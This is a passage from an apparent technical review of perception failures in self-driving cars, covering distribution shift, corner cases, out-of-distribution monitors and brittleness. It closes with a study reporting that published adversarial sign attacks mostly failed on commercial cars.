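Those are results for the detectors of 2019. Newer designs have the same weakness: *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that three recent versions of the YOLO detector and the transformer-based RT-DETR all lost accuracy steadily as damage to everyday photographs increased. For driving, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested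 them, with no adjustment, on another dataset, ACDC, which has real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The best detector in clear weather, YOLO11m, obtained these AP scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 65.2 |
| Person | 63.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 41.8 |
| Truck | 63.4 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 5.7 |
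| Bus | 62.3 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 26.0 | 13.9 |
| Average | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |

The average falls by 54 per cent at night, but half of that average comes from trucks and buses, which are rare in the night images. There are only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. For cars and people alone, the fall is about 27 per cent. The detector still performed poorly on people. At its reported operating point, it found 55 per cent of them in clear weather and 36 per cent at night, though many of those it missed may have been small and far away.

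Mahin and colleagues overstate their design when they describe it as isolating the effect of the weather. The clear images come from one dataset and the others from a second, with different streets and cameras. These differences appear to affect the fog results, where buses are easier to detect than in the clear images, since it is hard to see why fog would help. Clear images from the same streets as the foggy ones would have given a fairer baseline.

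Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but fog, rain and snow scatter the laser beams. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated 25 kinds of corruption at six strengths on 7,481 scenes and tested eight detectors on the resulting 1.1 million examples. Other benchmarks add misaligned sensors and deformed objects. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort all such changes into noise from the environment, the sensor and the object. A drop in the performance of any single component, such as a detector's average precision (AP), does not necessarily change how the car drives.

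In the most recent lidar results, detectors remain weakest on pedestrians. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that makes two older detectors, PointRCNN and SECOND, smaller while training them for robustness. On corrupted data from the German KITTI dataset, average precision for cars rose from 61.0 to 64.4 with PointRCNN and from 62.2 to 67.1 with SECOND. On corrupted data from ONCE, a second driving dataset, PointRCNN's score for pedestrians fell from 4.2 to 3.9.

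Simulated fog is only as realistic as the physical model used to generate it. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes an alternative that uses real data, a dataset with about 12,000 samples from the road and 1,500 from a fog chamber. In a chamber, experimenters can keep the scene fixed and change only the fog.

### From Germany to the United States

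Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment on moving a detector between countries. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, they put five lidar datasets into one format, trained detectors on each and tested them on all the others. The KITTI dataset was recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear daylight, and Waymo's in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. On the easier cars in the Waymo data, a PointRCNN detector trained on that data scored 85.3 AP in three dimensions, while one trained on KITTI scored 11.9.

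Wang and colleagues counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was at least 0.7. When they lowered that threshold to 0.4 or less on the German test data, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as the one trained on German data. These detectors had found most of the cars but drawn boxes of the wrong size, close to the sizes in their own training data. Germany's best-selling car was a compact about 4 metres long, while America's was a pickup truck of about 5 metres.

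Under a strict threshold, such an error can easily count as a miss. A box that is 15 per cent too small in each dimension, and lies entirely inside the true box, has an IoU of $0.85^3$, or 0.61, and fails. When boxes are compared from above, only length and width count, so the same box has an IoU of $0.85^2$, or 0.72, and passes. This helps explain why the German detector scored 45.2 from above and only 11.9 in three dimensions.

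Wang and colleagues then compared several corrections. These are the three-dimensional AP scores for the easier cars:

| Treatment | KITTI detector on Waymo data | Waymo detector on KITTI data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the average size difference to each output box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Resize the cars in the training data and retrain | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Retrain on ten labelled scenes from the new place | 70.9 | 67.0 |
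| Give each detected car its true size (a diagnosis, not a remedy) | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Train on the new dataset from the start | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Differences in car size alone account for about 90% of the gap in both directions. Adding the average size difference to the predicted boxes overcorrects, because the detectors had already adjusted the boxes slightly to fit the cars they detected.

A difference in car size between regions is partly a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the correct output for a given input. A lidar scans a car from one side, so the detector has to estimate how far the car extends beyond what is visible. The same laser points from a tailgate can belong to a longer car in Phoenix than in Karlsruhe. This is why information about the correct outputs in the new location, whether average car sizes or ten labelled scenes, helped so much.

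The result is encouraging for cars, but the study did not cover pedestrians. A single correction also cannot remove differences between sensors. In *AutoExpert* (2025), a newer lidar detector, CenterPoint, trained on the American dataset Argoverse 2, degraded severely on nuScenes, which was collected in Boston and Singapore. The two datasets' lidars differ in range, field of view and point density. Wang and colleagues had already seen how much the sensor used at test time matters. Their detector trained on nuScenes, which uses a single 32-beam lidar, scored higher in bird's-eye view on the Waymo and Lyft data than on nuScenes itself.

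### What more varied training data can repair

Developers can try to prepare a detector for unfamiliar inputs through augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. Michaelis and colleagues repainted their training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which makes surface texture less useful for recognising objects, and trained on both the originals and the copies. The detector's score on damaged Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, with almost no loss on clean images. Its score rose from 18.7 to 26.2 in the densest simulated fog, but only from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. Earlier work they cite found that training on one type of distortion did not help with others, so a developer who adds simulated rain should not expect it to help with snow.

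Generative models can produce copies of training images that are closer to the real condition. Xu trained a detector on 40,000 BDD100K images, varying the share taken at night from zero to half, and tested it only on night images. Xu then used CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to turn daytime training images into night ones, and reports better detection with these images than without them. A generator without constraints can also change what a scene contains. If it erases a pedestrian but the label remains, the detector trains on an incorrect label. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *All You Need for Object Detection*, that transferring what a model learns from synthetic data to real roads is still difficult.

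Data augmentation helps with covariate shift that developers can anticipate and simulate. It does little about concept shift, because the augmented copies keep their original labels.

Domain adaptation uses information about the new place, as Wang and colleagues did with car sizes. It suits a planned launch in a known city much better than a slow change that nobody has noticed, because someone must know that the old data no longer fits before collecting even ten labelled scenes. Some newer methods use a description of the new place instead of data from it. *UPRE* (2025) gives a vision-language model prompts about the weather and the type of city, and adapts a detector from Cityscapes to BDD100K and KITTI without images from either. Mean average precision was 1.4 to 4.5 per cent higher than with four earlier methods. These gains are fairly small next to those from ten labelled scenes with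 lidar, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

### What a second sensor adds

Cameras, lidar and radar fail in different conditions. If a camera and a lidar each missed 20 per cent of pedestrians in fog, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian 4 per cent of the time. If the fog hid the same pedestrians from both, the figure would be 20 per cent.

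Measurements of how often the camera and lidar disagree suggest that one is not a full substitute for the other. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that only the camera detected 13.7 per cent of pedestrians on nuScenes, 11.2 per cent on KITTI and 14.8 per cent on Waymo's data, along with between 3.8 and 5.3 per cent of cars. If darkness or glare keeps the camera from detecting those pedestrians, the lidar offers no backup.

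The effect of a shift also depends on how the network combines camera and lidar data. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares fusion detectors trained only on clean nuScenes data. All of them lost far more accuracy when the researchers corrupted the lidar data than when they corrupted the camera images, so in practice these detectors rely mainly on lidar. According to *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (2026), a change in the images' appearance also alters the representation that combines both sensors, which affects the final bounding boxes.

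One response is to use separate camera, lidar and fused branches, as the detector in *SARFusion* (2026) does. For each object, the detector chooses among the branches using an estimate of how reliable each is in the scene. A trained network produces that estimate, so unfamiliar weather can affect it too.

Benchmarks such as *MultiCorrupt* (2024) now corrupt both camera and lidar data in the same nuScenes scenes, at several strengths. But systematic tests of established fusion models were still limited in late 2025, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025). Fusion is probably the best of these remedies for darkness, which impairs the camera but has little effect on the lidar. It helps less in heavy snow, which affects both. It does not resolve whether a scooter rider counts as a pedestrian.

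### Larger and broader pretraining

Developers can also begin with a model trained on a much wider range of scenes. The camera-based detector in *WildDet3D* (2026) was trained on Omni3D, a collection of indoor and outdoor datasets, and then tested on Argoverse 2 without any training on it. It scored 43.4 AP across 26 classes, against 14.8 for an earlier detector in the same test. These scores don't measure how much accuracy the detector lost by leaving its training data, which would require a comparison with one trained on Argoverse 2.

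Training on varied data clearly helps models that estimate depth from a single image, but it has helped lidar detectors less. *UniFlow* (2025) notes that researchers have found it very hard to train one lidar detector on several datasets and beat the models trained on a single one. This may be because depth in metres means the same thing in every dataset, while detection datasets disagree about classes and about where the edges of a bounding box should go. The lidars also differ, from one 32-beam unit on nuScenes to a custom 64-beam unit on Waymo's cars.

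Pretraining and augmentation matter most where developers cannot obtain data from the new place. In a 2026 contest for fixed traffic cameras, entrants could not look at images from either the training city or the test city. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026) describes the winning entry, which relied on staged pretraining and altered colours and reached an average precision of 47.5 in the unseen city. Driving also changes a camera's viewpoint, which does not happen with a fixed traffic camera.

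Some abilities of a broadly trained model can also transfer to other countries better than others. In *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), a vision-language model trained on 200,000 driving samples from China described scenes in Europe, Japan, Korea and the United States consistently well, but its choice of driving action degraded much more.

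## Corner cases and whether a vehicle can recognise them

More varied training data helps most with conditions that developers can anticipate, such as fog, night or a new city. A corner case is a situation that developers did not anticipate, or one so rare that the data contain too few examples of it. The network may still handle it correctly. If it does not, the remaining safeguard is another part of the system that flags the input as unfamiliar and makes the car drive more cautiously.

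### Edge case, corner case and anomaly

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, define an edge case as a rare situation that "needs specific design attention" before a vehicle can deal with it safely. The designers have not allowed for it, but it occurs often enough across a full fleet to cause trouble. They define a corner case as a combination of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road. A corner case is not an edge case if the system can handle the combination without special design work.

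*A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vater and colleagues sharpened the distinction between edge cases and corner cases in 2023. Vater's team defined an edge case as one at the boundary of a single parameter, and a corner case as a combination of several parameters that are each normal. They also added the word "novel", because something new to the road may not stay rare. Rahmani's team defines an anomaly more narrowly, as a value far from the expected one, and so treats it as only one kind of edge case.

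Standards bodies have not settled what the terms mean either. Under the specification DIN SAE SPEC 91381, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), "the very presence" of a parameter can make an edge case. BSI, the British standards body, has used two wordings in its glossary. Its *Corner case* (2020) refers to a rare combination of values, while a note in its *Edge case* (2022) refers to a combination of rare values. A European workshop concluded that work on common terminology had to continue, according to ARCADE's *Proceedings Workshop Edge cases* (2021).

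The first electric scooters to reach a city are an edge case under most of these definitions, because designers have not allowed for them, they are new, and their presence could challenge a detector. They are also an anomaly, since the rider stands upright like a pedestrian but moves at 20 km/h. A few years later scooters are a familiar sight, but a detector trained on the old images is no better at recognising them.

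A person carrying a stop sign is harder to classify, because every part of the scene is ordinary. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed sign with a construction worker holding the pole. For the pedestrian, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. For the worker, it has to stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The worker is a corner case under Vater's distinction, but the scene is neither kind under the note in BSI's glossary, since workers and stop signs are not rare values. A program that looked for anomalies one object at a time would probably find none. The detector may even output correct boxes for both the worker and the sign, and the error would occur when the planner applies the rule for a fixed sign.

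Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, and "corner case" in its wide sense covers both examples. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) defines a corner case as an unpredictable, relevant object in a relevant location. The definition does not specify whether the object must be unpredictable to an engineer, a human driver or the network.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, make the answer depend on the training data alone. If $P_D$ is the distribution of the training set, a new input $x$ with right answer $y$ is a corner case when

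$$P_D(x,y) \approx 0$$

One paper distinguishes semantic corner cases, where an unfamiliar object appears in a familiar scene, from covariate ones, where fog or a sensor fault changes the whole image but the objects are of known kinds. It criticises earlier definitions for collecting examples that people find difficult. One such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

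Koopman has moved in the same direction, and in the newer essay counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. He adds that any mistake made without an equipment defect is "by definition" evidence of an edge case. This second claim goes too far. The best detector in the weather comparison by Mahin and colleagues missed 45 per cent of people in clear daylight, the condition it was trained on. If each of those misses is an edge case, the term no longer separates rare situations from ordinary errors.

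### When a corner case stops being one

Koopman, Kane and Black accept that, oddly, their definition means an edge case stops being one once engineers have identified and handled it. Schmidt and colleagues reach the same result by considering the training data, since adding examples to it raises $P_D$ above zero.

No list of corner cases can be permanent, because each case belongs to a particular version of a particular system. The scooter may be a corner case for one company's cars and routine for another's. A shared test set of corner cases also loses value once developers train on it. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a similar problem in software testing, the "pesticide paradox", in which a program debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

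For Schmidt's team, a situation stops being a corner case once the training data contains examples of it, while for Koopman's team it stops once the car handles it safely. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If the training set contained plenty of buses, they were no longer a corner case under Schmidt's formula, but the cars still did not handle them reliably. The formula also doesn't specify how many examples are enough. Koopman's older definition seems better for safety work because a team can test how the car behaves, though somebody still has to judge what counts as safe.

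### Taxonomies by level, sensor and method

The most widely used scheme, from a group at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen, sorts camera corner cases into five levels (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021, *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*).

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image has wrong values | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, a blinding low sun |
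| Domain | The surroundings look different throughout | Piles of snow, left-hand traffic after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | An unfamiliar thing appears | A bear in a residential street, a person with a wheeled walking frame |
| Scene | Familiar things appear in an unusual number or place | A demonstration, a tree lying across the road |
| Scenario | The unusual part is a sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

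The levels run from the easiest to recognise to the hardest, at least in theory. They do not rank danger, since even a pixel-level case such as a low sun can hide a pedestrian completely. At scenario level, the scheme also separates situations by danger and familiarity. Overtaking a cyclist is risky but familiar, joining a motorway may be new to the network but carries no extra danger, and the person behind the trailer is both new and dangerous.

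Schmidt and colleagues would remove that last example from the list. A pedestrian who emerges from behind a vehicle looks like any other pedestrian, and the training data may contain many of them. The difficulty is that the person was hidden, so the remedy is to slow down near parked vehicles, not to build a better detector. This seems right for the pedestrian behind the van, who is hard to save because only 0.6 seconds are available, not because they look unfamiliar.

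Heidecker and colleagues extended the levels to other sensors. Their scheme, which *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) reproduces in part, has separate rows for each sensor and splits the lowest level into hardware faults, such as a broken camera lens or a laser error, and physical effects, such as dirt on the lens or a disturbed laser beam. The split is useful in practice because a workshop can replace a broken lens, but glare will recur. The rows differ less at the upper levels, since a bear is an unfamiliar object in both camera and lidar data.

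Both schemes cover perception only. For movement, *Space, Time, and Interaction* (2022) divides unusual trajectories into 31 categories. Rahmani and colleagues review both perception and movement, and sort corner cases into three classes: perception-related, trajectory-related and knowledge-driven. Perception-related cases are inputs that can mislead the detector. Trajectory-related cases concern planning and control, and researchers often search for them with simple measures such as time to collision, which is the distance between two approaching road users divided by their closing speed. One study in the review found that a threshold of 2 seconds worked best for identifying near misses between vehicles and pedestrians.

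"Knowledge-driven" describes how someone found a case and not what kind of case it is, as the review acknowledges, so a single case can belong to two classes. Experts start from traffic rules, crash causes or known weaknesses of the vehicle, write the situation down in a formal vocabulary, and then judge whether it is rare and severe enough to matter. The advantage is that nobody has to wait for the situation to occur. The danger is that experts invent situations that cannot occur. One of the review's own examples combines heavy rain, a curve with a radius of at most 100 metres and a speed of at least 100 km/h. A car on that curve needs a sideways acceleration of

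$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{(27.8\ \text{m/s})^2}{100\ \text{m}} \approx 7.7\ \text{m/s}^2$$

which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. In heavy rain the car would probably have left the road before any software had to respond to the traffic ahead.

### The arithmetic of the long tail

The long tail consists of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Suppose that a kind of hazard occurs once every $d$ miles on average, at random. The probability that a fleet has not met it after $M$ miles is

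$$e^{-M/d}$$

If there are 10,000 such kinds of hazard, each with $d$ equal to 10 million miles, the car meets a hazard every 1,000 miles on average. After 10 million miles of testing, a fraction $e^{-1}$ of the kinds, or about 37 per cent, is still unseen, which is some 3,700 kinds. Even if engineers perfectly and immediately fix every kind they have seen, the average distance between hazards rises only to about 2,700 miles.

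More testing would be enough in this example, because after 100 million miles fewer than one kind of surprise, on average, would remain unseen. Whether more testing is enough in general depends on how thin the tail of rare surprises is. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imagined worlds, shown in the second and third rows here, in which a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles.

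| Kinds of hazard | Miles between meetings with one kind | Miles tested | Kinds still unseen | Miles between hazards at first | After fixing all kinds seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million | 37% | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 100 million | 1 billion | Almost none | 1 million | Over 20 billion |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1 billion | 99% | 1 million | 1.01 million |

Early in testing, a team can't tell whether surprises come in 100 kinds or 100,000, but it can find out later from how often they repeat. A billion miles of driving produces about 1,000 surprises in either case. With 100 kinds, each appears about ten times. With 100,000 kinds, about 995 of the 1,000 surprises are new, and the team keeps adding fixes without making the car noticeably safer.

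Koopman assumed these numbers rather than measuring them, and one slide in the same talk has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Song, Hu and colleagues also write, in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, that the failures that matter emerge only after hundreds of millions or even billions of kilometres.

The number of kinds of corner case depends partly on the network. If a detector trained on deer also finds elk and moose, the three animals count as one kind rather than three. Better generalisation therefore reduces the number of kinds in a way that adding examples one by one cannot. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) likewise recommends using observed cases to identify whole classes of unusual situation, and warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may not be enough.

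The formula also assumes that hazards arrive independently, but Koopman, Kane and Black point out that many do not. Halloween brings out many unusual-looking pedestrians on a single evening, and a blizzard or wildfire affects every car in the area. A large fleet might meet a new hazard hundreds of times before anyone has diagnosed the first failure.

### People who are rare in the data

Some road users are rare in the data only because of how developers collected it. Breitenstein's examples of unfamiliar objects put a person with a wheeled walking frame and a person on crutches in the same category as the bear, whereas bears are rare in residential streets and people with walking aids cross roads every day.

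*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) separates two problems that the object level of corner cases combines. A dog is a novelty to a network trained on Cityscapes, which has no class for dogs, so no output can be correct. A pedestrian in a winter coat belongs to a known class but has attributes unfamiliar to a detector trained on summer images, so the detector can give a correct output, and the question is how often it does. The same applies to wheelchair users and children if the detector has a class for people.

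Koopman's team found a failure of this kind in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where people wear it, so road workers and people in yellow raincoats were most at risk. Koopman's 2018 talk also shows misses that depend on the background, such as a person next to a light pole. These are single observations without miss rates, so they show that such gaps occur but not how large they are in current detectors. Breitenstein and colleagues give their examples as suggestions for recordings, not as test results.

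Ordinary benchmark scores would not reveal the size of the gap. Suppose that one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, and that a detector misses half of them but only 5 per cent of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is

$$0.999 \times 5\% + 0.001 \times 50\% \approx 5.05\%$$

which looks like 5 per cent. To measure the group separately, a test set with that mix would need 100,000 pedestrians to include 100 wheelchair users, and even then a measured miss rate of 20 per cent would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. It is far cheaper to record the group on purpose. Larger pretraining does not remove the need for this. The score of a broadly trained detector such as WildDet3D is still an average over classes, which can hide a weak subgroup within one of them and leaves out objects that annotators never labelled.

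### How out-of-distribution detection works

Since developers cannot collect every corner case, many researchers have tried to make the system recognise unfamiliar inputs while driving. This is out-of-distribution detection. It gives each input $x$ a score $\delta(x)$ and compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\delta(x) \ge \lambda:\ \text{familiar} \qquad\qquad \delta(x) < \lambda:\ \text{unfamiliar}$$

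A typical version works as follows.

1. Developers pass the training images through the trained network and store the values of one of its last layers, so that each image becomes a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. They define the score of a new image by its distance to the nearest stored points. The closer those points are, the higher the score.
3. They compute scores for familiar images that the network did not train on, and set $\lambda$ so that a chosen share of them, often 95 per cent, lies above it.
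4. In the car, the software computes the score of each frame and raises an alarm when it falls below $\lambda$.

These steps are attractive because none of them needs an example of a corner case. Other methods differ only in the score they use. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, should rebuild unfamiliar content badly, so the size of the error can serve as a warning. Rahmani and colleagues call it an unproven assumption that unfamiliar content will be rebuilt badly. Some methods predict the next video frame and measure how far the real one differs. The simplest methods use the network's own confidence, which is unreliable because it can be poorly calibrated, leaving the network confident in a wrong answer.

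Most of this research concerns image classification, where each picture has one label. A street scene contains dozens of objects, and a small crate on the road may hardly change a score for the whole image. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use two branches. One computes a score for the whole image, to catch fog or a sensor fault. The other looks for unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel. For each pixel, the network outputs a number $\kappa_k$ for each of $K$ known classes, which grows with the evidence for that class, and the uncertainty is

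$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa_k}$$

With 20 classes and every $\kappa_k$ equal to 1, the sum is 20 and $u$ is 1, its highest value here. If the value for "car" rises to 181, the sum is 200 and $u$ falls to 0.1. But $u$ would also be 0.1 if "car" and "truck" were each at 91, even though the two classes would be equally likely. So $u$ measures only how little the pixel resembles any known class.

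Ferreira and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting wrong outputs. A detector may find every pedestrian in front of a strangely painted house that scores as unfamiliar, or miss a pedestrian in an ordinary scene without triggering an alarm. The group argues that researchers should judge these methods by how well they catch the network's errors. When it tested several methods this way, the results were unsatisfactory despite good figures in the original papers. Most methods based on out-of-distribution detection produced many false alarms and missed many errors.

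A threshold that looks strict on a benchmark can raise too many false alarms to be useful on the road. If 5 per cent of familiar frames fall below $\lambda$, a camera running at ten frames a second produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. In the example with one hazard every 1,000 miles, a car averaging 30 miles an hour drives for about 33 hours between hazards and processes 1.2 million frames, of which 60,000 would raise false alarms. In practice, false alarms cluster because neighbouring frames are alike. Software can require several alarms in a row before it reacts, but this also delays the response to a real hazard. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

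### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the perception network while the car drives, and out-of-distribution detection is one way to build one. Traditional safety monitors check the vehicle's decisions, for instance by comparing the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. They do not check the list of obstacles itself, so they cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian.

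*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, describes monitors that use the raw sensor data, the values inside the network, the network's output, or a combination of these. A monitor on the raw data can detect water drops on a lens, but it has no access to the network's interpretation of the image. The values inside the network carry more information, but researchers have found no general rule for which layer to use. A monitor on the output is quick and simple but has the least information to work with.

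Consistency checks can still be useful. A real object should not vanish and reappear in successive frames, so flickering boxes suggest an error. The system can also compare a camera's output with that of a second camera or a lidar. If the lidar measures a solid shape where the camera's network has labelled open road, at least one of them is wrong. These checks don't depend on whether the object is familiar, so they would work on an unfamiliar scooter as well as on a car, provided that the second sensor detected it. They don't help with the worker holding the stop sign, because all the sensor readings agree and only the meaning of the scene is unusual.

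Rahmani and colleagues describe a system by Elhafsi and colleagues that turns a scene into a written description, then uses a large language model to check whether anything in it is odd. The model's answers agreed well with human judgement. However, the description cannot include an object the detector missed, and language models are slow compared with the time a vehicle has to react.

Computing time also limits the choice of monitor. Running several networks and comparing their outputs is among the more promising methods, but the car may not have time to run the extra networks. Yatbaz and colleagues cover only modular systems, and most of the output checks need bounding boxes, which an end-to-end model may not produce.

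There is some evidence that monitors can help the whole system. Ferreira's team describes an experiment with an aircraft that uses a neural network to taxi, in which a combination of four monitors kept the aircraft on the runway throughout the test data. However, a runway is far more uniform than a city street, and the aircraft can simply stop on it.

### After the alarm

Responding to a corner case may be harder for a car than recognising it. In most studies, Ferreira and colleagues found, the monitor only raises a flag, and the researchers do not examine what the vehicle should do next. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the usual plan, in which a Level 3 system hands control to the driver and a Level 4 system performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Handing over is dangerous when there is little time to react. Emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway, particularly if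 the alarm was false. Switching to a simpler controller might be safer, but it is difficult to build one that finds pedestrians without a neural network.

Milder responses exist for particular problems. Software can remove haze from an image, switch to a backup sensor, or replace an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with "vehicle". The broader label suits many corner cases, because detecting that something solid is in the way is often enough for planning. None of these responses helps if the system cannot identify what went wrong.

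Robotaxi companies also use remote assistants, whom the car can ask for advice. Koopman considers them necessary for the foreseeable future and lists what they require. The car must recognise that it needs help, which is far from solved because networks tend to be overconfident in these cases. The assistant must then understand the scene, have the time and authority to act, and make no mistakes. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds. At 50 km/h a car travels about 140 metres in ten seconds, so it has to slow down or stop safely before the answer arrives. Remote assistance is too slow to help when a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead.

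A vehicle that requests help in time can still receive a wrong answer. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin sent a remote assistant a query about whether the vehicle in front was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the robotaxi drove past a stopped bus with its red lights on. Unusual events can also produce many requests at once. A power cut that disables a city's traffic lights could leave hundreds of cars waiting for a limited number of assistants.

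False alarms matter much less when nobody has to act on them immediately. Companies can run the same detectors over recorded drives to choose images for labelling and retraining, a use that Breitenstein and colleagues also recommend. In the example above, a detector that flags 5 per cent of familiar frames still cuts 1.2 million images to about 60,000, and a person can dismiss each false alarm in a few seconds. This helps only if the flagged frames include the hazard, and the detector may miss a scooter rider whom the network confidently labels as a pedestrian.

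## Unstable and overconfident detection, and its effect on tracking

A detector can also fail on kinds of people it has learned to recognise, in weather its training data covered. It may detect a pedestrian in one frame, miss them in the next and detect them again in the third. The confidence scores on its bounding boxes may be far higher than its accuracy justifies. The tracker has to estimate the person's position, speed and direction from these unreliable detections. In two of the best-documented crashes of self-driving cars, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, the sensors detected a pedestrian whom the software failed to track.

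### Brittleness

Abrecht and colleagues call a network brittle if changes to its input that leave the local meaning alone can cause large changes in its output. For two images $x$ and $x'$ with the same right answer $y$, a brittle detector may give

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{but}\quad f(x') \neq y$$

Distribution shift is a difference between two collections of data, while brittleness is a network's tendency to respond differently to inputs that mean the same thing. A detector that finds a pedestrian in only one of two consecutive frames from a clear afternoon is brittle, even if both frames are typical of the training data. A detector that labels a scooter rider "pedestrian" in every frame is consistent, and its error comes from shift. Fog and sensor noise can involve both problems, because they may be rare in the training data and they don't change the right answer.

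Ordinary changes to an image can alter what a network detects. Abrecht and colleagues cite an example in which researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey and the network detected a person, apparently because guitars and people tend to occur together. Willers and colleagues cite work in which shifting or rotating an image was enough to change the output. A moving car produces such changes constantly, because each frame is a slightly shifted and enlarged version of the one before.

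The score threshold can make the flicker worse. Suppose the detector gives a half-hidden pedestrian scores of 0.52, 0.48, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.51 in five frames, and the software discards boxes below 0.5. The network's output hardly changes, but the tracker receives a box only in the first, third and fifth frames. A lower threshold would keep all five boxes, but also more false ones.

### Attacks on published models and on cars in the shops

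Attackers can deliberately search for inputs that make a detector fail. Li and colleagues distinguish digital attacks, which alter the image data too slightly for a person to notice, from physical attacks, which add something to the scene, such as a sticker on a sign or a pattern on a vehicle. Willers and colleagues consider physical attacks especially relevant to driving because the attacker can change the street without breaking into the car's computer. Researchers have fooled both camera and lidar detectors with physical attacks, and Li and colleagues cite one attack on all the sensors of a fusion system at once, so a second sensor is not a complete defence.

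Nearly all of this work used academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the results carry over to commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models from leading brands in the United States and reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, which gave five functions to test. The researchers prepared each attack on two academic models, making 30 combinations, and tested each combination in three drives.

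In 28 of the 30 tests, the car read the sign correctly every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and they worked in all three runs. The original papers had reported success rates below 50 per cent for these two attacks on unfamiliar models, so this function was more vulnerable to them than the academic models had been.

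Wang and colleagues say the many failures are likely due to a memory they discovered in three of the four cars. After detecting a sign for one second, these cars remembered it for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of working at each of ten independent moments, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent. The memory also makes it easier to create a false sign. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of working at each of ten such moments, its chance of working at least once is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between about 50 and 90 per cent to 6.6 per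 cent or less.

The calculation is sound, but memory does not explain the differences between the cars tested. Of the two that read stop signs, the one with a memory failed, while the one without resisted every attack. Two cars are too few to show what effect memory has, and differences between the detectors may have mattered more.

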